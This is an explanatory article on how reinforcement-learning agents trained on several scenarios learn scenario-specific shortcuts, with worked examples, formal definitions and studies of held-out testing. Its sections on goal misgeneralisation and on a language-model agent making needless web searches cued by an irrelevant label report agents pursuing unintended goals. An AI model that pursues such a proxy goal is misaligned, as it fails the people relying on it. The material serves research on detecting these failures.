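# Testing for scenario-specific shortcuts in agents trained by reinforcement learning on several scenarios

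## What is a scenario-specific shortcut, and why does a good training score not rule one out?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated or real world, collects numerical rewards for what it achieves, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Developers often train one agent on several versions of a task, such as the same game on several maps, hoping it will learn a strategy that also works on new maps. The agent may instead recognise each map from some incidental feature and use a trick that fits only that map. Such a trick is called a scenario-specific shortcut. An agent that relies on these shortcuts can still score well on every training map, so they can stay hidden as long as it encounters only those maps.

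### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of enemy positions, and chooses an action. The world responds with a reward, which is a single number, and with the next observation. An episode is one complete run of this loop, from a starting situation to an end such as reaching a goal or running out of time. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

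G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to an agent that needs 17. Discounting therefore gives agents a slight incentive to finish sooner.

The policy, written π(a|o), is the learned rule that assigns a probability to each action a given an observation o. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The value function V(s) is the average return the agent will collect from situation s onwards if it keeps following its policy.

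Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used training algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It alternates between collecting data with the current policy and updating the policy several times on that data. The updates make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion (20 per cent, say) in one cycle, so that a single batch of data cannot severely damage the policy.

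### Scenarios, levels and contexts

An environment is a simulated world with its own rules, observations and actions. A scenario is one configured version of a task in that world. A level is one concrete instance of a scenario, often randomly generated, which the agent plays for an episode. For example, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, used PPO in a wildfire simulation to train a coordinator that assigns tactics to a fleet of firefighting aircraft. They trained it on two scenarios, Palisades and Pyrenees, which differ in geography, weather and response time but have the same fleet and available tactics. Each level is one fire in one of the two regions, with its own ignition point.

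The usual mathematical description of such training is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a variable c, the context. A draw from a distribution p(c) picks the context at the start of each episode, and the context then stays fixed until the episode ends. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the context determines everything about the resulting decision problem except the set of actions. Training seeks the policy with the highest return averaged over contexts, which *NASimJax* (2026), a framework for training agents to probe simulated computer networks for weaknesses,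 writes in the form

J(π) = E over c ~ p(c) of [ E(G | π, c) ].

With two equally frequent scenarios this is just the mean of the two average returns.

A context can be as broad as a map or as specific as the number a game uses to generate one level. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels of a game and test on the full range of levels. The agent may or may not observe the context. Some developers supply it through a scenario identifier, an input that is often a row of zeros with a 1 in the current scenario's slot.

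To measure how well a policy carries over, researchers keep some scenarios or levels out of training and compute the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = average return on training scenarios − average return on held-out scenarios.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap only alongside the held-out score. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The gap also shrinks if the held-out scenarios are easier than the training ones and grows if they are harder.

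### A formal definition

Divide what the agent observes into two parts. Let u stand for the features that the task depends on and v for all the rest. For a robot arm that tidies a table, u would include the positions of the objects and the instruction, and v would include the camera angle and the background. A policy is free of shortcuts if

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u) for every combination of u and v.

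In words, changing v while holding u fixed does not change the probability of any action. A policy that breaks this condition relies on v. The definition follows Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, who add that shortcuts arise when u and v are not independent in the training data, so that some values of v appear mainly with certain values of u. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations, without reward, but the condition concerns only the finished policy, so it applies equally to one trained by reinforcement learning.

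The equation must hold for every combination of u and v, including those absent from training. If each value of u always appears with the same value of v in training, we cannot compare actions across different values of v for the same u, so every policy satisfies the equation trivially on the training data. A violation can then appear only in combinations that training left out.

The designer also has to decide what counts as u when defining the task. For example, if the designer wants a robot to work only under the left-hand camera, the camera angle belongs to u.

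### The red and blue walls

For example, an agent might have to turn left or right in a maze. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it takes the wrong turn. In scenario A, the walls are red and the goal is on the left, while in scenario B, the walls are blue and the goal is on the right. Training uses each scenario half the time.

The policy "go to the goal" looks for the goal and walks there, while "red means left" turns left between red walls and right between blue ones without looking for the goal. Here u is the goal's side and v is the wall colour. Crossing u and v gives four cells, but training covers only the two on the diagonal (left with red, right with blue).

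| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Red walls | Scenario A (training): "go to the goal" 1.0, "red means left" 1.0 | Crossed: "go to the goal" 1.0, "red means left" 0.0 |
| Blue walls | Crossed: "go to the goal" 1.0, "red means left" 0.0 | Scenario B (training): "go to the goal" 1.0, "red means left" 1.0 |

Both policies average (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.0 in training. On the two crossed cells, "go to the goal" still averages 1.0, so its generalisation gap is 0, while "red means left" averages 0.0 and has a gap of 1.0. In terms of the definition, when the goal is on the left, "red means left" turns left with probability 1 between red walls and 0 between blue ones, while "go to the goal" turns left with probability 1 in both cases.

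A policy can also use the shortcut only some of the time. One that relies on wall colour in 30 per cent of episodes and on the goal in the rest still scores 1.0 in training, but scores 0.7 in the crossed cells.

Averaged over all four cells, "red means left" scores 0.5, the same as an agent that tosses a coin. The scores for individual cells distinguish them, since the coin-tosser gets 0.5 in each cell and "red means left" gets 1, 0, 0 and 1. A held-out set of new mazes with red walls and the goal on the left would not reveal the shortcut, because "red means left" and a policy that heads for the goal would both score 1.0 on it.

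Experiments on robots use the same crossing. Xing and colleagues trained a robot policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the viewpoint-B instruction under viewpoint A, it carried out the viewpoint-A task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of test into a measure, the shortcut rate, which is the percentage of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the visual cue instead of the one named in the instruction. The measure is useful because a robot can also fail a crossed episode without taking a shortcut, for example by fumbling the right object.

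### Why reward cannot separate the two policies

Training ranks policies by the return they earn in training episodes. In scenarios A and B, "go to the goal" and "red means left" make the same turns and collect the same rewards, so the objective J(π) is the same for both. More episodes do not help distinguish them, because both policies would earn a reward of 1 in every additional red maze with the goal on the left.

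*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. This is closely related to shortcut learning, but the emphasis is on a mistaken goal rather than a mistaken rule. In the paper's example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so it could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Such a level never provides a training signal against the wrong goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is measurably worse than optimal for the right one.

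A few distinguishing levels are often not enough to rule out a shortcut. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and every return lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops short of the optimum by some amount ε, and if α is no larger than ε, training may produce such a policy. In the maze, if one training episode in a hundred came from a crossed cell, "red means left" would score 0.99, and a developer who is content with 0.98 would accept it.

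That theorem shows that training can end in the wrong policy, but not how often it does. Something other than reward must determine which policy an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then placed them in mazes with two objects. The training reward doesn't determine whether an agent trained on red crosses should prefer a blue cross or a red ring, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape generally affected their preferences more than colour did. The type of network also matters, since Gerigk and colleagues found very different shortcut rates in robot models trained on the same demonstrations.

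Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one wildfire coordinator on two scenarios, Palisades and Pyrenees. Within the same training budget, it performed as well in each scenario as a coordinator trained on that scenario alone. A sound general strategy would produce that result, but so would a policy that distinguishes the two scenarios and uses a separate routine for each.

### Four kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts differ in what the policy uses in place of u. The policy may recognise the scenario and repeat the answer that worked there, run a fixed sequence of actions, follow a correlated cue, or rely on a habit tied to the interface.

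Recognition and replay require only a feature that identifies the scenario. A scenario identifier is designed to do this, but a skyline or a starting position can work equally well. Xing and colleagues tested three robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large dataset that combines many separate collections of demonstrations. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a coke. That task occurs in only one of the collections, and the spoon is in a different one. Xing and colleagues attribute the error to the scene's appearance, which influenced the policies more than the instruction did.

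A fixed action sequence requires even less, because the agent need not observe the world. *SMAC*, a set of combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II, became a standard test of cooperation between agents. *SMACv2* (2022) describes training open-loop policies on it, which see only the time step and their own agent number. These policies did as well as policies with full observations on the easy scenarios, and still won often on several of the hard ones. Since they could only memorise, their success shows that a memorised sequence can win those scenarios, but not whether ordinary agents with full observations rely on one.

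With a correlated cue, the agent does respond to the situation, but one irrelevant feature changes a decision. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematical problems, for which it does not. They put a line resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. They then gave the agent school arithmetic problems with and without the label. It searched the web on 0.9 per cent of the plain problems and 40.1 per cent of the labelled ones, an increase of 39.2 points. For an agent trained without the label, the increase was 1.4 points. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4 per cent to 83.0, because an agent can search, ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. Such a habit would therefore barely lower a reward for correct answers. When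 the cue was instead an instruction about the format of the answer, accuracy fell further, from 93.4 per cent to 81.6.

Yang and colleagues define this kind of shortcut by two conditions. The cue must raise the probability of choosing a tool well above what the task warrants, and the tool must give no advantage on that task. Without the second condition, a cue that prompted useful searches would count as a shortcut.

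Habits tied to the interface are a problem mainly for language-model agents, which see their tools through names, formats and written descriptions. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that a policy that relies on a familiar tool name, or on a tool's place in the list, makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that reads the descriptions. The difference appears when the tools are renamed. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the tools in a simulated web shop but kept the descriptions and tasks the same. The score of AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on recorded episodes from that benchmark, fell from 61.2 to 4.44 when synonyms replaced the names and to 3.08 when meaningless symbols did. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, improved slightly under both changes.

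These figures have two limitations. AgentLM learned from recorded examples, not from reward. Meaningless names also cut GPT-5-mini's score from 36.2 to 1.25, so they may have made the web shop itself harder. AgentLM's sharp drop with synonyms is stronger evidence, because GPT-5-mini lost only two points with them.

These kinds of shortcut can overlap. "Red means left" is a correlated cue, but because the maze takes only one turn to solve, it is also recognition and replay. The distinction becomes useful in longer tasks, where a cue may affect a single decision, while recognizing the scenario triggers an entire routine.

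### When acting differently is right

Some tasks require an agent to behave differently in different scenarios, so such differences do not by themselves show that it has learned a shortcut. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example. The context c is 0 or 1, the action a is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally common and nothing in the observation reveals which one holds, every policy averages 0.5. A policy that observes the context can score 1.0 every time by choosing action 1 in context 0 and action 0 in context 1.

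When the context is hidden, a good agent should try to infer it as part of solving the task. *MATE* (2026) writes the best policy for a contextual Markov decision process as a function of the current state and the agent's belief about the context, given the episode so far. For example, a firefighting coordinator that sees flames spreading faster than expected should infer a strong wind and change its tactics.

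Whether a difference in behaviour is adaptation or a shortcut therefore depends on the reason for it. Wind changes how the fire spreads, so it belongs to u, and a policy that responds to wind will also respond sensibly to wind in a third region. The outline of the Pyrenees on the map may coincide with a certain wind in training, but a policy that relies on the outline will repeat its Pyrenees tactics on a day when the wind there is different. To tell the two apart, one can change the suspected feature without changing the rewards or how the world works, and check whether the behaviour stays the same, as it should if it is legitimate adaptation.

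Whether using a scenario identifier is a shortcut depends on whether the agent can observe the wind. If it cannot, the identifier is its only evidence of the wind, and using it is the best the agent can do in the training scenarios. If the agent can observe the wind but relies on the identifier anyway, it is taking a shortcut. The training scores may be identical in the two cases, and in both, what the agent has learned from the identifier won't help it in a new scenario, because the identifier has no slot for it.

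## Why does training on several scenarios still produce shortcuts?

In the red and blue maze, the shortcut and the general strategy earn equal rewards in training, but in more complicated levels the shortcut can earn more. An agent that recognises a level and remembers its layout can take risks and skip searches in ways that would be unwise in an unfamiliar level, so it finishes sooner and fails less often. Even when recognising the level gives no such advantage, training can produce a shortcut because of the agent's habits, the features its network learns most easily, or how the scenarios differ.

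### Recognising the level

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran et al., 2020) compares the problem to speedrunning, in which players who know a game by heart race through it. In its model, the same sequence of actions in a given training level always produces the same observations and rewards. Once the agent knows which level it is in, it can repeat the best sequence. It may recognize the level from the background or from events. For example, if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, meeting them identifies the level.

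A policy that uses only what carries over to new levels can provably score lower on a finite training set than one that also exploits the identity of each level. One experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. A standard agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. A developer who looked only at scores on the 500 levels would therefore have picked the agent that does worse on new levels. On the training levels it solved, the more general agent also took about 4.7 more steps on average than the standard agent, in a game whose episodes last 45 to 50 steps. The difference varied widely from level to level, but it is consistent with the more general agent playing more cautiously.

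*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how an agent can fail by mistaking a new level for one it was trained on. The agent is in a maze and sees only the squares next to it. In every level, a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal, but one training level also has a quicker route that doesn't follow the trail. An agent that recognises this level from its first observation can earn more by taking the quicker route than by following the tiles. If a new level has the same first observation, the agent will probably try to follow the memorised route and miss the goal.

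To measure recognition, Garcin and colleagues use the mutual information between the policy and the level:

I(π; L) = H(i) − H(i | π)

Here L is the set of training levels and i is the level the agent is playing. H(i) is the uncertainty about i before we see the policy's action probabilities, and H(i | π) is the uncertainty left after we see them. With four equally likely levels, H(i) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the action probabilities always reveal the level, I is 1.39. If they only narrow it down to two levels, I is 0.69, and if the policy acts identically in all four, I is 0.

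A policy can have a high value of I without using a shortcut. In the red and blue maze, the scenario can be identified from the turns of either policy, "red means left" or "go to the goal", so I is ln 2 for both.

The mutual information appears in an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which Garcin and colleagues adapt from Bertran and colleagues:

gap(π) ≤ √( 2D² · I(π; L) / n )

The number of training levels is n, and D is the width of the range of possible returns when that range is centred on zero. The bound is tighter when there are more levels or when the policy reveals less about the level. Suppose returns run from −0.5 to 0.5, so D is 1 and no gap can exceed 1. With 200 training levels and I equal to 1 nat, the bound is √(2 × 1 / 200) = 0.1. If the policy reveals the level completely, I is ln 200, or 5.3 nats, and the bound rises to 0.23. With two levels, both completely revealed,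 the bound is √(2 × 0.69 / 2) = 0.83, which rules out very little.

However, the gap can be much larger than 0.23. If each of 200 levels requires a different password, a policy that has memorised all 200 passwords earns the maximum in training but fails in almost every new level, so its gap is close to 1. The discrepancy arises because the theorem that Bertran and colleagues proved uses a different quantity, the information that the learned policy contains about the whole set of training levels. For the memorising policy, this includes every password, so their bound allows a gap of 1. Information about the current level's identity is much easier to measure, but it captures only part of what a policy can memorise.

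The evidence that agents use level identity is therefore mainly empirical. Across the 16 Procgen games and several ways of choosing training levels, Garcin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between the generalisation gap and the level information in the agent's network. However, a small gap does not guarantee that an agent performs well. Choosing training levels to suppress level information reduced the gap more than any other method they compared, but it also gave the worst scores on new levels, because the agent had learned less overall.

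The theorem also assumes that the training levels are drawn independently at random from the same distribution as the held-out levels. Two regions picked by hand, such as Palisades and Pyrenees, don't meet this assumption, so the bound doesn't apply to a third region. Varying the ignition point gives the wildfire coordinator many levels within each region, which may help it handle new fires there, but it still trains on only two regions.

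### How predicting returns encourages recognition

Many agents use one network both to choose actions and to estimate the value function. Its first layers turn the observation into internal features, which feed two separate output layers, one for each task. Sharing the first layers helps because value prediction gives them an additional training signal. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the *DRED* paper, argue that sharing also pushes those layers to encode which level the agent is in.

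Suppose two levels open with almost the same view, but the agent earns a return of 1.0 in the first and 0.6 in the second, perhaps because the goal is further away in the second. If the network cannot tell the levels apart, its best prediction for both is 0.8, with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 in each. Training adjusts the network to reduce that error. If the levels differ in a background detail, such as the colour of the sky, the network can eliminate the error by detecting that detail and adding 0.2 to its prediction in the first level and subtracting 0.2 in the second.

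In general, the return the agent should expect in level i is

Vᵢ = V + vᵢ

where V is the average over all levels consistent with what the agent has seen, and vᵢ is a correction specific to that level. The corrections average out to zero, so a network that ignores them is still right on average. But its error on the training levels reaches zero only if it learns the corrections, and for that it has to identify the level.

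Features that identify the level help the value function predict returns, because returns differ between levels. But the policy can also use these features to choose actions. Once the shared layers encode the colour of the sky, a small adjustment is enough for the policy to associate a sky colour with a memorised route.

Consistent with this explanation, Garcin and colleagues found more level information in networks that predicted value more accurately on the training levels. This is a correlation, and it might also appear in an agent that had learned more overall. The question is easier to study when the policy and value predictions come from separate networks, and *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines what each network encodes.

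### When the agent's own behaviour creates the cue

The correlations so far have come from the levels themselves, but an agent can also create them through its own behaviour. Early in training it tries many actions and reaches the same place by many routes. Later it settles on a few routes, and features that used to vary independently start to occur together. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

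The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, -1 for reaching the wrong one and -0.1 for each step. It always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the signal all the way. It can do this because it has a memory of recent observations.

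As training proceeds, however, the agent settles on one path for green and another for purple. From then on, it can work out the signal from its location. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal every time. This works until something pushes the agent off its path. To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent with a green signal then ends up on the purple path, and if it goes by location alone, it continues to the purple goal.

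The formal definition compares what the agent observes under its own policy with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent's network retains, such as its location. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. On the left is the reward that follows in the situations the policy actually visits. The "do" on the right means that we set the retained features by hand and consider every situation compatible with them, including those the policy never visits. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always brings a reward of 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If we place the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward can be 1 or −1. The two sides differ,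 so the policy has confounded the representation.

Agents trained with PPO behaved as this account predicts. Their returns on both the normal and icy mazes rose at first, but their returns on the icy maze fell as they settled on fixed paths. Suau and colleagues also changed the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much this changed the agent's action probabilities at each location. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's actions near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, the agent had stopped using the signal there and used it only at the start.

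The same decline appeared in two other small worlds. In one, the agent fetches a key and then opens a door, and it comes to treat being far along the corridor as proof that it has the key. In the other, the agent always takes the top row, so it stops checking which row it is in and fails when an obstacle diverts it to the bottom row. Here the observation contains everything the agent needs, so the problem can arise even in tasks that don't test memory.

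How the agent collects its training data makes a large difference. PPO learns only from episodes produced by its current policy, so once the policy settles, the data cover little besides its usual routes. Deep Q-learning (DQN), an older algorithm that estimates the return of each action, learns from a store of past experience. DQN agents still performed well in the altered mazes when they stored 100,000 steps, which included plenty of early exploration. Their performance there also declined when they stored only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20 per cent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze but not in the key-and-door task.

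Suau and colleagues designed all three worlds as tiny grids to make the effect visible, and the experiments do not show how often it occurs in realistic tasks. The researchers cite earlier findings that fit the explanation, including agents that used a game's timer or background clouds to track their progress. *Breaking Habits* (2025) adds that researchers have studied similar confusions in agents that learn by imitation, but those agents do not help create the correlations they rely on.

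Careful scenario design may not prevent shortcuts, because the agent's own behavior can create them. In the icy maze experiment, training included both signals, and the agent could have reached any location after either one. The designer had left no correlation between signal and location, but the agent created one by choosing its routes. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot trained to fetch coffee and make copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to fetch coffee but returns with copies instead, because it has learned to make copies whenever it is in that room.

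The formal definition of a shortcut given earlier covers reliance on irrelevant features, but policy confounding can also lead an agent to ignore a relevant one. In the icy maze, both the signal and the location are relevant, and the agent fails because it ignores one of them. A test that varied only irrelevant features would not detect this failure.

### Salient features and early goals

When several features would earn the same reward, the agent tends to learn the ones its network picks up most easily. Brown and Young showed this in maze experiments where agents learned to reach a coloured shape. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, covering three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal each, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, and every episode used a new maze so that agents could not succeed by memorising layouts.

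For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour and two new shapes, making 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first. The scores that summarise an agent's preferences work like chess ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. The accuracy of about 90 per cent reported earlier covers only pairs for which the agent had a clear preference.

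Crosses had the strongest influence on what the agents later pursued, and black had the weakest. The walls of the mazes were also black, which may be why agents trained on black objects learned to rely on shape.

Earlier training also affected what agents preferred later. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also interfered with learning in the second. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. The rule it had already learned, "go to red things", still worked, so there was little pressure to learn about crosses.

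A developer who adds a new scenario to an existing agent's training could have the same problem. If an old cue still works in the new scenario, further training may strengthen the agent's reliance on that cue instead of teaching the agent the feature the developer intended.

To predict such preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w. Each object also has a list of ten numbers, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The value of an object to the agent is

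v = φ · Sw

where S is a 10 × 10 table that determines how quickly training raises the value of each feature and how far it spills over to others. When a maze contains two objects with values v₁ and v₂, the predicted chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

The method then simulates training. In each stage it adjusts w step by step in the direction that most increases the chance of reaching that stage's goal. A balancing term with weight τ stops the goal's value from growing beyond 1/τ. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced, so early preferences carry over unless later training changes them. If w starts at zero, training on a goal φ gives any other object φ′ the value

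v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The fraction measures how similarly the network treats the two objects. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, training on a red cross raises the value of the red cross to 1.43, that of a blue cross to 0.90, and that of a red ring to 0.35. The model therefore predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross more often than the red ring.

Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of the clear cases. A version that used only the most recent goal managed 77.3 per cent, so earlier training matters, but a version that used every goal and left out their order reached 87.1 per cent. Order had a strong effect in some pairs of goals that shared a feature, but over the whole collection it mattered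 much less than which goals the agent had trained on.

These percentages describe how well the models match the data used to fit them. In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal and used it to predict outcomes for agents trained on two. Its error was about half that of a model that treated every outcome as equally likely. It is less certain whether the particular preferences would recur elsewhere, because all the agents used PPO and the same kind of image-processing network, and each was trained with only one seed. Other studies have also found that this kind of network favours shape over colour.

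### Scenarios that differ in everything at once

Training on more scenarios may not remove a shortcut if each new scenario changes everything together. Suppose a developer replaces the red and blue mazes with ten mazes, each with its own wall colour and its own goal position. The agent can still predict the goal's position from wall colour in every training maze. It has to memorise ten pairs of colour and position instead of two, which is harder, but a large network can easily do it.

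Xing and colleagues call this problem fragmentation. Their argument concerns robot policies that learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. The training data for these policies often combine many separate collections, each of which tends to have its own room, camera position and set of tasks. In one such combined dataset, Open X-Embodiment, they found that only 165 of the roughly 182,000 distinct tasks occurred in more than one collection.

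They measure the correlation between the relevant features u and the irrelevant features v on a scale from 0 to 1:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

I(u, v) is the mutual information between the two, and H is the entropy, a measure of variety in bits. For two equally large collections that have no values of u or v in common, and within which u and v vary independently, this becomes

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

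where C adds up the variety of u and v inside each collection. The red and blue mazes have one goal side and one wall colour each, so C is 0 and the correlation is 1. Now suppose each scenario has four equally likely goal positions and four equally likely shades of its wall colour. Each of these contributes 2 bits, C is 8 and the correlation drops to 0.33. The shade still reveals the scenario, but that only narrows the goal down to four positions, so the agent has to look for it.

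Variety within each scenario therefore makes the shortcut less useful but does not remove it. To remove it, the scenarios must share features. For example, if red and blue walls appear equally often with every goal position, the agent cannot use wall colour to predict where the goal is. A small overlap is not enough, just as rare distinguishing levels are not.

In a simulation with a robot arm, Xing and colleagues trained policies on two groups of demonstrations, each with its own object positions and range of camera angles. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. Policies that had failed every swapped test passed some when the camera ranges were wider or closer together. In a separate test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, which made the camera angle a more precise clue to the task. Success on unfamiliar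 combinations fell to zero.

They also returned to the real robot that had learned to associate each of two viewpoints with one instruction. It succeeded in only 20 per cent of tests with the pairings swapped. After they added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75 per cent and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. Each of the original two tasks was still shown from only one viewpoint, so a modest amount of shared data was enough to teach the robot that the viewpoint did not determine the task.

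Fragmentation can also arise by accident within a single collection. In one set of robot recordings, people moved around in the background as the work went on, so the background changed at the same time as the task. A list of the intended differences between scenarios would not have included this correlation.

The reasoning about correlation also applies to reinforcement learning, for any feature that the scenario fixes and the agent cannot change, such as the terrain on a map. The wildfire coordinator's two regions differ in several such features, so any of them could reveal the region and, with it, the tactics that worked there. Adding a third region with its own terrain, weather and response time would increase variety, but any of these features could still reveal the region. Training on a Palisades fire with Pyrenees weather would begin to separate weather from the other features.

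## How should held-out scenarios be chosen, and what do their scores show?

A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the cue and the right action. In the red and blue maze example, the agent trained on red mazes with the goal on the left and blue mazes with the goal on the right, all with corridors of 10 or 20 squares. Testing it on a thousand new red mazes with the goal on the left would leave the link between color and the right action intact. The table lists the main kinds of held-out test for this agent according to what they change, roughly from weakest to strongest.

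| Held-out test | Example | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random levels of a known scenario | A new layout with red walls and the goal on the left | Routes memorised for single levels | "Red means left" |
| Values between those in training | Corridors of 15 squares | Separate routines for 10 and 20 squares | "Red means left" |
| Values beyond those in training | Corridors of 40 squares | Action sequences of a fixed length | "Red means left" |
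| New combinations of known factors | Red walls and the goal on the right | "Red means left" | Cues that the developer did not think to separate |
| A whole scenario left out | Green walls and the goal straight ahead | Routines that need a familiar scenario | Cues that all the scenarios share |

### New levels of a known scenario

In the late 2010s, the most common reinforcement learning benchmarks used the same levels for training and testing. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, which can generate separate levels for each. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. With the better of two networks, agents trained on 100 levels scored 99 out of 100 on those levels and 67 on new ones. With 500 training levels the test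 score was 80, and with 4,000 it was 96, compared with 98 on the training levels. The number of levels needed depended on the task, and in a second environment made of random mazes, a small gap remained even at 64,000 levels.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which each success led to the next level and any failure ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, it was clear that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

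The same pattern appears outside games. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, used PPO to train agents to break into simulated computer networks of five to eight machines. One group trained on four fixed networks, one of each size, while a second group trained on a newly generated network in every episode. The first group scored about 195 on its four networks but failed on 100 new ones. The second group scored about 167 on both training and new networks. Simon and colleagues suggest that the first group had memorised which action to take after each sequence of observations. That would explain the scores, but the experiment did not test what the agents' decisions relied on.

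New levels from the same generator share the regularities of the training levels. Every CoinRun level starts the agent at the far left and puts the coin at the far right. An agent that has learned to reach the right-hand end, rather than to look for the coin, would score equally well on training and test levels.

### New values and new combinations

To break this kind of regularity, the developer needs to control what changes. Kirk and colleagues point out that when a single random number determines everything about a level, the developer can choose only how many levels to train on. They recommend environments that generate some details at random but let researchers set the important factors directly.

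One example has two factors, friction and gravity. In training, one factor varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 is within the trained range, while a test with friction at 0.2 is outside it. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that the agent has encountered separately but never together.

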